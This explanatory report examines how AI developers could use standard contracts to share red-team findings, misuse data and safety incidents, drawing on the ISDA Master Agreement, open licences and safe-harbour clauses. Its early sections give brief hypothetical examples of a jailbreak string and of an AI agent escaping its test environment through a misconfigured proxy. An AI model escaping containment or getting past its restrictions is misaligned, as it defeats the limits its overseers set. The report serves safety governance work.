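# Standard contracts for sharing safety incidents between AI developers

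## What AI developers would share, and what stops them

AI developers learn a good deal about how their models fail by testing them before release, monitoring how customers use them, and investigating when they misbehave. Much of this information would help competitors, who build similar systems by similar methods and can expect similar failures. A standard contract would let developers share it with one another on known terms. The text would be written in advance, and many developers could sign it with few or no changes. Banks, universities and airlines have long used such contracts for their own purposes.

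Suppose a researcher at one developer finds a string of text that, added to a request, makes the company's model give instructions it would normally refuse to give. Rival models were trained on much the same material and probably have the same weakness. The researcher wants to call someone they know at a rival, and a company lawyer has to decide whether to allow it. No contract covers the call. Describing the attack would reveal something about how the company's filters work, a follow-up email could turn up in a lawsuit, and the two companies compete for the same customers. The lawyer's easiest choice is to wait, because nobody will blame them for harm done through another company's model.

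### Four kinds of information

A red-team finding is a weakness that people or programs discover by testing a model as an attacker would. A developer that receives one can run the same attack on its own model the same day, then retrain the model or adjust its filters. Misuse data are records of how users tried to use a model for harm, including their accounts, prompts and methods. The recipient can search its own logs for the same people or pattern, which is useful because a user banned by one company can open an account with another. These records also describe identifiable people, so sharing them raises privacy questions that sharing the text of an attack does not.

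A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or escaped or defeated the limits set on it. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) might get out of its test environment through a badly configured network proxy. Another developer that learns the cause can check its own proxies right away. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did no harm. In the same example, the agent might find the opening, but an engineer closes it in time. A developer that hears about a near miss learns which safeguard held and which one nearly failed. Near misses are also the easiest events to keep quiet about, because no outsider knows about them.

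Passing any of this to a competitor is different from notifying a regulator, though people often confuse the two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them most clearly. The Forum is a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information. In its issue brief, information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, and a law or order usually requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, often under time pressure, and the affected developer's own staff do most of it. In the example, the call to the rival would be information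 sharing. If someone had already used the attack to cause serious harm, the company might also have to report it to a government, and its engineers would be working on the response.

The distinction matters for contracts because the three activities can interfere with each other. The Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses and other early warnings better than mandatory reports do, and that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. The argument is plausible, but the Forum's members would carry the reporting duties and have an interest in keeping them narrow. According to its slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US standards agency NIST, the Forum itself takes no part in mandatory reporting.

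### Four legal frictions

The first obstacle is negotiation. Before a researcher can call another developer, the two legal departments have to settle what the recipient may do with the information, who inside the company may see it, how long it must stay confidential and which country's law applies. This can take weeks, and by then an attack circulating online may be common knowledge.

Sharing an incident can also expose trade secrets, because a good description of a failure tends to include details of the system that failed. Trade-secret law generally protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and disclosing it to a competitor without safeguards can end the protection. The recipient also takes a risk. If it later ships something similar, the sender may accuse it of copying, so a cautious lawyer for the recipient may prefer not to receive the report.

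Liability is another obstacle to sharing. A frank written account of what went wrong is useful evidence for anyone who sues over it, and during the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over documents. Sharing also creates a record that the recipient was warned, and a recipient that did nothing will find it hard to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

The fourth friction, antitrust, gets the most public attention. US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging information can help competitors coordinate even without an agreement. Discussing an attack string has no obvious bearing on prices, but a full account of an incident in an unreleased model might reveal when the company plans to release it. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists projected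 release dates and pricing plans among the contents that would make a safety exchange risky. He nevertheless thinks that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration if challenged. In his view, companies hold back because they are uncertain about the law. Anthropic asked in a 2024 submission to the US government for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits.

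A lawsuit has since given the lawyers more to worry about. In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Six days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay that called for a slowdown and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs built their complaint from such public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. A call about a jailbreak (an attack that gets a model past its own restrictions) is very different from a pact to slow development, but lawyers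 who have seen public remarks used in a complaint will be more cautious about private conversations.

Specialists are less worried about antitrust. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about a coordinated slowdown, a harder case than incident sharing. Most opposed a special exemption even for that, and several thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation, ideally with some guidance from the agencies. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Antitrust law therefore seems more to create doubt about sharing incidents and weaknesses than to prohibit it.

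A contract addresses some of these four frictions better than others. It can deal with negotiation and secrecy directly, since both are matters between the parties. It does less about liability, because an injured person who never signed the contract can still sue and demand the documents. Its main use in dealing with antitrust is to keep information such as prices and release plans out of the exchange, and to leave each company free to decide how to use what it has learned.

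### The commercial explanation

Commercial interests may also be the real obstacle, rather than legal risk. A developer that tells a rival about its failures risks customers, investors and journalists finding out. If buyers care about safety, sharing a good defence also gives away a selling point. Every company would therefore like to receive warnings but has less reason to send them. On this view, a firm that wanted to share would find a way, and legal risk gives unwilling firms a respectable reason to decline.

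Outsiders can't easily tell whether legal risk or commercial interest stops companies from sharing, because companies would stay silent in either case. The Forum's brief mentions both, warning that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The difference should show once the legal obstacle is removed. If law was the problem, sharing should rise soon after a standard contract or a protective statute arrives, and it should include embarrassing material. If commerce was the problem, companies will sign but send little, or send only what they can share without harm to themselves, such as attacks that outsiders have already published. Airlines, hospitals and cybersecurity firms have all had some legal protection for long enough to show which of these happened.

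### What a common text saves

If *n* companies all want to share with one another and each pair negotiates its own contract, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 contracts, because each company has *n* − 1 partners and each contract covers two companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum would need 15 contracts, and a group of 120 would need 7,140. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, had more than 120 member organisations when it proposed a reporting framework for AI agents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). If each company instead signed a common text once, the group of six would need 6 signatures and the group of 120 would need 120. A 121st member would then sign the common text instead of negotiating 120 new contracts.

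Someone has to write the common text, and getting many companies to agree on it costs more than getting two to agree. If a pairwise contract takes *c* hours of lawyers' time, the common text takes *F* hours to draft and each company spends *s* hours reviewing it before signing, the common text is cheaper when

*F* + *ns* < *cn*(*n* − 1)/2.

If two companies need 40 hours to negotiate a contract, and each company needs 5 hours to review a standard one (figures chosen only for illustration), a standard contract saves six companies time as long as drafting it takes under 570 hours. For 120 companies the limit is 285,000 hours, far more than any drafting committee would spend. The saving is therefore modest for a small group and very large for a large one. Six companies would need only 15 separate contracts, which companies as rich as the Forum's members can easily afford, so if those six share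 little with each other, the cost of negotiating is a poor excuse.

Separate contracts can also impose different rules on sharing and using information about attacks. Company B may learn of an attack from company A under terms that forbid passing it on, so B cannot warn company C, which remains exposed. B's contract with company D may allow it to use shared attacks in training while its contract with company E does not, so engineers have to track where each example came from. A single standard contract with one permitted-use clause removes both problems.

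Standard terms come in several forms, which reduce negotiation and signing to different degrees. A master agreement is a contract that two parties sign once to set the general terms for all their later dealings. If every pair uses the same form, they have less to negotiate, though each pair must still sign. With adherence, a company joins a multilateral agreement by signing one letter and is then bound to every other member. An open licence, a public permission on fixed terms, needs no signature from the recipient, which makes it easy to use but unsuitable for anything secret.

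### How terms gain value, and why bad ones last

Lawyers value familiar wording for more than the time it saves. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) distinguishes learning benefits from network benefits. Learning benefits come from past use, because earlier users have found the drafting errors, courts may have ruled on what the words mean, and the people who rely on the term already know it. Network benefits come from future use. If many firms will use the same term, later rulings will clarify it for all of them, and lawyers who understand it will be easy to find. A contract tailored to one company may fit better when it is signed and still be worth less, because nobody knows how a court will read it.

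*Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* (1997), by the same authors, tested the theory on event risk covenants, which protect bondholders against events such as a debt-financed takeover and became common in the late 1980s. It reported moderate to strong support for learning or network effects and for costs of switching away from a term once a firm had used it. Bonds have thousands of issuers and regular litigation, whereas a safety-sharing agreement would have a few dozen members who would be reluctant to sue one another over confidential material. Its terms would have to acquire a settled meaning in some other way, perhaps through guidance published by whoever maintains the text.

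Shared wording also spreads mistakes. Coyle observes in *The Butterfly Effect in Boilerplate Contract Interpretation* that a court's interpretation of a standard clause can change the meaning of identical language in thousands of other contracts. Kahan and Klausner describe three ways a poor term can survive for a long time: a term that was once good goes out of date, a term is bad from the start but spreads anyway, or some firms adopt a term that suits most others when they need a different one. A sharing agreement written for chatbots could easily go out of date if its definition of a vulnerability covered jailbreaks but not agents that break out of a test environment.

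Lawyers' own incentives add to the inertia. Kahan and Klausner point out that clients judge a lawyer largely by how contracts turn out, and that a standard term has a narrower range of outcomes than a new one. A lawyer who fears for their reputation may therefore choose the standard term even when a custom one would probably serve the client better. Kahan and Klausner had outside law firms in mind but thought the analysis might well apply to in-house lawyers too. The same caution could lead an AI developer's lawyer to refuse the first sharing agreement they see but be comfortable with one that twenty other companies had signed.

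The best-known case of a bad contract term that lasted is the *pari passu* clause in government bonds, which promises that the debt will rank equally with the borrower's other debts. *Lawyers, Humility, and LLMs* (2026) recounts that in 2000 a court read the clause in a way most specialists thought wrong, and that the lawyers who drafted these bonds kept using the same words. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, by Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott, found that over 90 per cent of the contracts issued afterwards made no attempt to clarify the clause. From 2011 New York courts adopted a similarly disputed reading. *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi and colleagues, 2017) reports that meaningful revisions began to appear only in late 2014, after borrowers had issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected wording.

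Gulati and Scott concluded that existing theories did not explain this delay. They blamed the economics of large law firms, which depend on a high volume of transactions and give individual lawyers little reason to fix a form. That explanation may not apply to AI developers, whose in-house lawyers do not depend on deal volume, but the difficulty of moving first probably does, because a company that changes a shared clause on its own loses the benefit of sharing it. In *Revising Boilerplate* (2019), Choi, Scott and Gulati found that widespread change depended on industry-wide events that signalled to each lawyer that others were about to revise their clauses. A sharing agreement can provide for such events from the start by naming a body that proposes amendments and a date on which all signatories adopt them.

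## The ISDA Master Agreement in derivatives trading

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) has maintained standard contract wording for derivatives traders since 1985. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. In an interest rate swap, for example, one party pays a fixed rate of interest on an agreed sum and receives a rate that moves with the market. ISDA's Master Agreement is for privately negotiated derivatives, which two parties trade directly instead of on an exchange. Their gross market value, roughly the cost of replacing them all, was $21.8 trillion in June 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025*.

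### Trades without contracts

The modern swaps market began in 1981 with a currency swap between IBM and the World Bank, and dealers were soon making trades faster than their lawyers could document them. Each dealer used its own contract, so the two sides had to reconcile their terms for every trade. ISDA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025), an anniversary issue of its magazine, describes lawyers arguing for the terms they knew, whether or not those terms were better. Traders agreed swaps orally and left the paperwork for later, sometimes for months. Drafts stalled in the back office, which some dealers called the "Document Hotel".

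In ISDA's *Starting Out* (2025), a discussion among early members of the market, George Handjinicolaou remembers learning what a swap was from a 200-page telex that recorded one. Carolyn Jackson recalls that many swaps matured before the documents were in place. If one party had failed in the meantime, the other could not have been sure what terms applied.

Ten dealers met in Florida in March 1984 and decided to write a standard contract. Their first draft failed because it looked too much like one firm's contract. Two lawyers, Jeffrey Golden and Dan Cunningham, then suggested agreeing on vocabulary first. The result was a 26-page dictionary of terms, published in 1985, which parties could use in their own contracts. The dealers set up ISDA that May, partly to hold the copyright.

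A standard contract followed in 1987, in two versions. One covered US dollar interest rate swaps under New York law, and the other covered several currencies under either New York or English law. The market soon settled on the second. The 1992 version covered every kind of derivative, so two firms could put all their trades under one contract. ISDA revised it again in 2002, after a review that, according to Walker (2003), a member of ISDA's documentation committee, drew on the Russian and Malaysian financial crises and the collapse of Enron. One change gave firms a single method for working out what a defaulting party owes, instead of the two in the 1992 version.

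### How the documents fit together

An ISDA contract has four main parts. The master agreement is a printed text that the parties do not edit. It sets out when payments are due, what counts as a default and how a party can end the trades. The parties make their choices and changes in a schedule, where they can pick the governing law or add events of default. A credit support annex covers collateral, the cash or securities that one party hands over to secure what it owes. Each trade also has a short confirmation giving the amount, dates and rates. If the parts conflict, the schedule overrides the master text, and a confirmation overrides both for its own trade.

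Confirmations can be short because they use terms defined in separate booklets, one for each kind of product. Golden thought that a single contract covering every product in detail would have been too long to use. Keeping the definitions separate also helped ISDA win over the foreign exchange and equity desks, which were wary of a form that interest rate traders had written. Each market had its own working group and worked at its own pace.

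### Netting, with an example

Section 1(c) of the master agreement makes the master text and all the confirmations a single agreement. This matters most when one party goes bankrupt. If every swap were a separate contract, a liquidator could enforce the ones that favoured the bankrupt firm and abandon the rest, which lawyers call cherry-picking. Under a single agreement, the liquidator has to keep or abandon them all together. Close-out netting builds on this. When one party defaults, the other can end all the trades, value each one and combine the values into a single sum that one side owes the other.

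Suppose Bank A and Bank B have three swaps with each other. At today's rates the first is worth $60 million to A, the second is worth $30 million to A, and the third is worth $70 million to B. If *V*ᵢ is the value of swap *i* to A, then A's exposure to B, meaning the most it could lose if B failed today, is

without netting: Σ max(*V*ᵢ, 0) = 60 + 30 = $90 million

with netting: max(Σ*V*ᵢ, 0) = 60 + 30 − 70 = $20 million.

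Now suppose B fails and its ordinary creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar. Without netting, A has to pay B's liquidator the full $70 million on the third swap and recovers only $36 million of the $90 million it is owed on the other two. A pays a net $34 million instead of receiving $20 million, a loss of $54 million. With netting, A claims $20 million, recovers $8 million and loses $12 million.

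| | Without netting | With netting |
|---|---|---|
| A's exposure to B | $90 million | $20 million |
| B's exposure to A | $70 million | $0 |
| A's loss if B fails | $54 million | $12 million |

If B had already handed over $15 million in collateral under a credit support annex, A's net exposure would be only $5 million.

In this example, netting cuts the two banks' combined exposure by 87.5 per cent, from $160 million to $20 million. ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) puts the reduction across the real market at 85.3 per cent at the end of 2025.

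Ending the trades quickly also matters. A dealer usually offsets each trade with an opposite one, so when a counterparty fails, the dealer loses one of the two. Comotto explains in *The case for close-out netting* that the dealer then has to fix the value of the lost trades promptly so that it can replace them before prices move further.

### Amending thousands of contracts at once

A new version of the master agreement does not change contracts that firms have already signed. This became an urgent problem before January 1999, when the euro was due to replace 11 national currencies. Tens of thousands of trades referred to those currencies, and lawyers worried that some parties would try to get out of their contracts by arguing that the contracts had lost their purpose. Renegotiating each contract was impractical.

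ISDA's lawyers devised the protocol, a published amendment that firms adopt by signing a letter of adherence. The letter amends a firm's contracts with every other firm that signs, but not its contracts with firms that don't. Golden took the idea from the International Court of Justice. A country can accept the court's jurisdiction with exceptions, and it can bring a case against another country only on matters where both have accepted that jurisdiction.

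A contract in English law normally requires an offer by one party and an acceptance by the other, so the lawyers also needed a precedent for a contract among firms that had each signed a letter separately. They found one in a case about an 1894 yacht race in which the *Satanita* sank the *Valkyrie II*. The Court of Appeal held the *Satanita*'s owner liable to the other owner because both had agreed to the yacht club's rules.

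1,139 firms and other bodies adhered to the 1998 protocol, nearly three times ISDA's membership at the time. Amending a contract between every pair of them would have taken 648,091 agreements, although most pairs probably had no trades with each other. In 2012 ISDA added questionnaires to its protocols, so that firms could adhere to a common text and still supply details specific to their trading relationships.

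A later protocol dealt with the end of LIBOR, an interest rate that many derivatives used as a benchmark. ISDA (2020) invited firms to sign in private before the launch and planned to publish their names together, so that the public list would not start empty. In *Countdown to New Fallbacks*, O'Malia (2021) counted more than 5,900 adherents less than two weeks before the new terms took effect. Linklaters' *ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol becomes effective* reports that the number had passed 12,000 by the time the terms took effect.

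Regulators encouraged firms to sign. JD Supra's *The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, Inc. (ISDA) has launched the ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol* reported that an official at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said the regulator would ask hard questions of firms that had not signed. The high numbers are therefore better evidence that adherence is easy than of how many firms would have signed without pressure.

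### Opinions, statutes and courts

Two banks can agree to net their debts, but their contract alone cannot bind a bankrupt bank's other creditors. ISDA has explained that netting is enforceable under English and New York contract law outside bankruptcy, but that it must also be enforceable if the counterparty goes bankrupt. That depends on the law of the counterparty's home country, which overrides the contract.

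A bank with counterparties in fifty countries therefore needs a legal opinion for each country. ISDA commissions these opinions so that its members do not each have to pay for their own. It had opinions for nine countries in 1990 and for 90 jurisdictions by June 2025, according to an announcement on Mondo Visione.

The opinions also help banks reduce the capital they must hold. Regulators require banks to hold capital against their exposures, and a bank can use the smaller, net figure only if it is sure that netting would be enforceable in an insolvency. Globe Law and Business' *Close-out Netting* notes that regulators often ask for a legal opinion to confirm this. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recognised netting for this purpose in 1995. At the committee's basic capital ratio of 8 per cent, and ignoring its other adjustments, Bank A in the example would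 need $7.2 million of capital without netting and $1.6 million with it. Habib Motani, a lawyer who worked on the 1992 agreement, told ISDA that this saving persuaded many more firms to adopt standard documents.

Where the law was unfavourable, ISDA lobbied to change it. It published a model netting statute in 1996 and urged governments as far apart as Japan and Kazakhstan to legislate. Japan took years to act, passing its law in 1998 with support from the central bank. By about 2009 more than 30 countries had passed laws to support netting, according to a paper from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works on private law.

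The main objection to these laws is that they favour one creditor over the others, and Motani (2021) acknowledges that some authorities see netting this way. In the example, netting saves Bank A $42 million, and if the recovery rate stays the same, that money comes from what B's other creditors would have shared. ISDA responds that netting makes the whole financial system safer. It also said in a letter that it knew of no case in which netting had failed in a country where ISDA had published a favourable opinion. ISDA has an interest in saying so, but such a failure would have been hard to miss.

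Courts had to settle what some of the wording meant. Under section 2(a)(iii), a party does not have to pay while the other is in default. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, some firms that owed Lehman money on balance chose not to end their trades and relied on this clause to stop paying. In 2010 an English judge, Mr Justice Briggs, who called the agreement "probably the most important standard market agreement used in the financial world", ruled that a payment suspended under the clause was extinguished once the trade reached its final payment date. The ruling surprised market participants.

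ISDA got permission to intervene in the appeal and argued that the debt survived. The Court of Appeal agreed in April 2012, holding that the clause could suspend payment indefinitely without cancelling the debt (ISDA, 2012).

A New York bankruptcy judge had already ruled differently in 2009, holding that a company called Metavante could not use the clause to withhold payment from a bankrupt Lehman company. Metavante had to pay more than $6 million, according to *Lehman Bankruptcy Court Holds ISDA Swap Counterparty in Violation of Automatic Stay* (Ellenberg, 2009). The judge based the ruling on the US Bankruptcy Code, so even perfectly clear drafting might not have changed the result.

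### Costs of the standard

Firms still have to negotiate a schedule with each new counterparty, which is slow. The flexibility that made the form acceptable also gave lawyers more terms to dispute. In its 2025 plans, ISDA was still promoting digital tools to remove bottlenecks in negotiating and signing documents, four decades after dealers first met to deal with the backlog.

Firms keep using old versions of the ISDA Master Agreement for years after a new one is published. When the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan collapsed in 1998, most of the ISDA contracts covering its derivatives still used the 1987 version. The 1992 version took about two years to become most firms' first choice for new counterparties, and the 2002 version spread more slowly than ISDA had expected, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA's Ugly Duckling*.

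Flaws can remain after a revision. Reed Smith's *Section 2(a)(iii) the suspense continues* (2012) notes that the relevant wording is identical in the 1992 and 2002 agreements. The Court of Appeal's ruling made its meaning clearer but did not solve a practical problem the UK Treasury had raised in 2009, that the administrators of a failed bank could not tell when, or whether, they would be paid. ISDA proposed a limit of 90 or 180 days on withholding payment. Adams Drafting's *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement Isn't a Contract-Drafting Masterpiece* calls the agreement's drafting "pretty ragged", though based on a quick look at the first four of its 28 pages.

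Dealers also had considerable influence over the rules. Only dealers could join ISDA at first, and their customers were not admitted until 1987, a decision that one former chairman remembers as somewhat controversial. The early drafters wanted disputes over the value of a trade to go to leading dealers for quotations, because dealers would answer faster than a court. This was practical, but it gave dealers a lot of influence over what their customers owed.

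The dealers did not always benefit from the result. In the Lehman case, four corporate customers used section 2(a)(iii) to withhold payment from a dealer. ISDA's membership has also broadened, and by 2025 dealers made up 21 per cent of members and end users 47 per cent. But these figures don't show who drafts the contracts. About 100 of some 600 members helped prepare the 2002 agreement, and large firms with specialist lawyers can most easily spare the time for this work.

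### What would work for safety incidents

AI developers could follow ISDA in agreeing on definitions before a contract. Companies that cannot yet agree on a contract may still be able to agree on what counts as an incident, a near miss or a red-team finding. ISDA published its dictionary before any standard contract existed, and the backlog of paperwork began to shrink within weeks. Developers could also copy ISDA's division into fixed terms, company choices and a short document for each exchange of information, though the history of ISDA schedules is a reason to keep the choices few.

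Adherence would also suit AI developers. If they signed in private before a joint launch, no company would have to be the first to announce that it shares its failures with rivals. Under the reciprocity that Golden borrowed from the International Court of Justice, a developer could agree to exchange red-team findings but not data on misuse, and only with companies that had made the same choice.

A central body could also commission legal opinions on antitrust and trade secrets for all its members, but an opinion cannot change the law. Netting needed statutes because it affected creditors who had never signed the contract. Keeping incident reports out of an injured person's lawsuit would probably need legislation for the same reason. Even with the backing of major banks and some central banks, ISDA took years to get netting laws passed.

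An incident-sharing agreement would be harder to enforce than the ISDA Master Agreement. When a swap ends early, the parties can usually work out what one owes the other and pay it. If a company leaks a rival's unpatched weakness, money cannot make it secret again, so a sharing agreement has to depend more on controlling who receives the information.

The biggest difference is that both sides of a swap expected to benefit, while an AI developer that reports an incident may get nothing back. Dealers were already trading swaps before they had a standard contract, and their backlog of unfinished paperwork showed the demand. In incident sharing, a member that reports nothing receives the same warnings as one that contributes. Even in derivatives, many firms adopted the standard documents only after regulators made it cheaper to use them. AI developers have less reason to start sharing, so they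 would probably need a stronger incentive.

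## Open licences and uniform research agreements

ISDA's contracts bind only the firms that sign them. An open licence needs no signatures because the owner of a work gives everyone permission at once on published terms. Programmers have relied on such licences for decades, and companies have since written versions for data and AI models. Universities that exchange biological materials such as cell lines still sign a contract, but each signs a common one only once, and its scientists then complete a short letter for each exchange.

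### Permission without a signature

Copyright law forbids copying most software and writing without the owner's permission. An open licence gives that permission on conditions. Someone who breaks the conditions is copying without permission, so the owner can sue for infringement without proving that the user ever agreed to a contract. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Court of Milan ruling that breaking the terms of one open-source licence ended the permission, which made commercial distribution of the software an infringement.

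Open licences set different conditions. Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes licences for text, images and other works, uses different combinations of four: credit the author, make no commercial use, publish no altered versions, and release any adaptation under the same licence. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone who distributes a program must offer its source code on the same terms, an arrangement known as copyleft. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 mainly require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice with each copy.

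Copyright protects the wording of a report but not the facts in it. A developer could use a licence to stop others from republishing its account of how an agent escaped, but not to stop them from checking their own systems for the same fault. An open licence therefore suits a developer that wants the lesson to spread, but not one that wants to limit who learns something or what they do with it.

Copyleft does not solve the problem of members who take warnings and give nothing back, because its duties generally begin only when someone distributes the work. An AI developer that improves a copyleft test set and uses it only inside the company does not have to share the improvements.

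### Licences for data and models

Because copyright protects facts poorly, people who share data have sometimes relied on contract law as well. In version 1.0 of the Linux Foundation's *Community Data License Agreement*, using the data counts as accepting the agreement. The agreement also states that the benefits to each side are sufficient consideration, the exchange of value that a contract normally requires in US and English law.

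The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, released a shorter version of its permissive data licence in June 2021, and IBM and Microsoft published datasets under it the same day, according to the foundation's *Enabling Easier Collaboration on Open Data* (2021). People may use, change and share the data if they follow the licence's few terms, which the foundation says do not include crediting the source.

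People who attach a licence to the AI data and models they publish usually choose an ordinary permissive one. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that permissive licences made up 70.8 per cent of the licence labels on datasets and 62.8 per cent of those on models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing both. However, about three-quarters of the datasets and two-thirds of the models on the site carry no recognisable licence label.

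Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) restrict what people may do with a model. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed using licences to make such restrictions legally enforceable. Typical terms forbid using a model for harassment, disinformation or malware. The developers of the language model BLOOM and the code model StarCoder adopted such licences, and Meta and Google put similar restrictions on Llama and Gemma, respectively.

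McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL licences covered 12.1 per cent and conventional open-source licences 61.5 per cent. They also ran a website that generates a RAIL licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. Users created more than 300 licences in 14 months, with little publicity. Licences written by different companies also had much wording in common, so drafters can converge on shared terms without a body like ISDA to organise them.

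These figures show how many people attach restrictions, not how many users obey them. McDuff and his co-authors found good tools for counting licences but very few for detecting violations. A program can search public code for a model's name, but it can't easily detect whether someone is using that model for surveillance.

### How conditions disappear

In a 2026 study, Jewitt and his co-authors traced 232,270 chains in which someone trained a model on a dataset and someone else built the model into an application. They checked whether the type of licence on the dataset still appeared on the application. Permissive licences still appeared in 95.1 per cent of cases, but for every type that imposed stronger obligations, the figure was below 7 per cent.

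Only 4.2 per cent of the AI-specific licences attached to models reappeared on the applications that used those models. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had their own licence, 314 left StarCoder's restrictions off their licence label. Someone who builds on one of those applications may never learn that the restrictions exist.

Jewitt and colleagues' conclusion for owners, that "a restrictive license is not enforcement", is sensible despite the study's limits. The study compared labels rather than full legal texts, and it missed most Hugging Face models because only about 7 per cent declare their training data. A changed label is also not always a breach, because a developer may have a good argument that training on the dataset was fair use and needed no licence.

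People often fail to meet even the easiest licence conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.5 per cent of the permissively labelled datasets and 95.8 per cent of the models lacked the licence text that permissive licences require people to include. By contrast, 74.2 per cent of applications on GitHub, where programmers have had longer to form the habit, included both the licence text and a copyright notice.

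An open licence can't grant rights that the publisher never had. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence although the authors had not given permission. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by publishing an attack that an outside tester had supplied in confidence, or conversations that belonged to its users.

### A signed agreement for training data

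Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development* is a better starting point for confidential material. It is a public template with comments explaining each clause, but the two parties have to sign it. The recipient may use the data only to train one named model. It must protect the data, limit access to people who need it, report any breach promptly and delete everything when the agreement ends, by default after a year. If a court demands the data, the recipient must first tell the provider, where the law allows, so that the provider can ask for a protective order.

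The agreement also addresses the recipient's fear that the provider will later accuse it of copying. The provider gives up any claim to the trained model and to anything people develop with it. Confidentiality doesn't cover information that the recipient already had, obtained lawfully elsewhere or developed independently. A developer receiving a rival's red-team findings would want both protections.

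Other terms would need to change. Microsoft wrote the template for open-source projects, so it requires the recipient to publish the trained model, which most leading developers would refuse to do. The template's optional cap on damages doesn't apply if the recipient breaks confidentiality or misuses the data. That exception might deter a developer that receives hundreds of reports and fears a mistake by one careless employee, but without it the sender would have little protection.

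### Safe-harbour promises to researchers

Outside researchers who probe a company's systems without permission can break anti-hacking laws and the company's terms of service, even if they only want to report a flaw. Companies can reduce this risk by publishing a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who follow set rules.

In 2014 the security company Bugcrowd and the law firm CipherLaw wrote a reusable promise, which Bugcrowd published. In March 2018 Dropbox went further by declaring that research within its policy was "authorized" under the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The legal scholar Amit Elazari turned such language into a template, and that August she and Bugcrowd launched disclose.io, which combined all three texts. *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), disclose.io's history of the wording, records that the project put its terms in the public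 domain in 2021, so any company can copy them.

A company that adopts disclose.io's *Safe Harbor* clause promises not to start or support legal action over accidental, good-faith violations of its policy. It waives the parts of its terms of service that would prevent the research, and it won't sue researchers for getting around technical controls. If someone else sues, the company will make it known that the researcher followed its policy.

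It is hard to say how many companies have made this promise. The project's directory listed 426 organisations in December 2018. In November 2020, it grew from 981 entries to 3,524 in one update because a program had imported companies' published security contacts. The project warns that a listing does not prove that a company offers a safe harbour.

HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws, introduced its own standard safe harbour wording in 2022. GitLab, KAYAK and Yahoo were early adopters. HackerOne now includes the wording in new programmes by default, so a company's lawyers don't have to propose it. A company that doesn't want it has to ask for it to be removed.

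HackerOne also recommends that companies protect researchers without first requiring them to accept any terms, never withdraw protection retroactively, and not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. A developer that reports its own failures to rivals would want similar assurances, because it would be reluctant to send a frank report if the recipient could later decide that the protection had never applied.

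### Extending the promise to AI testing

Wording written for security research doesn't fully fit AI research, because a researcher who gets a model to give dangerous advice may not have broken into anything. The US Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so it can't stop a company from suing.

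US copyright law also forbids people to bypass technical measures that protect copyrighted works. AI researchers sought an exemption, but the Copyright Office did not grant one, partly because it thought the ban did not cover common testing techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that the Office's view gives researchers an argument in court but no safe harbour, and that other techniques may still be risky.

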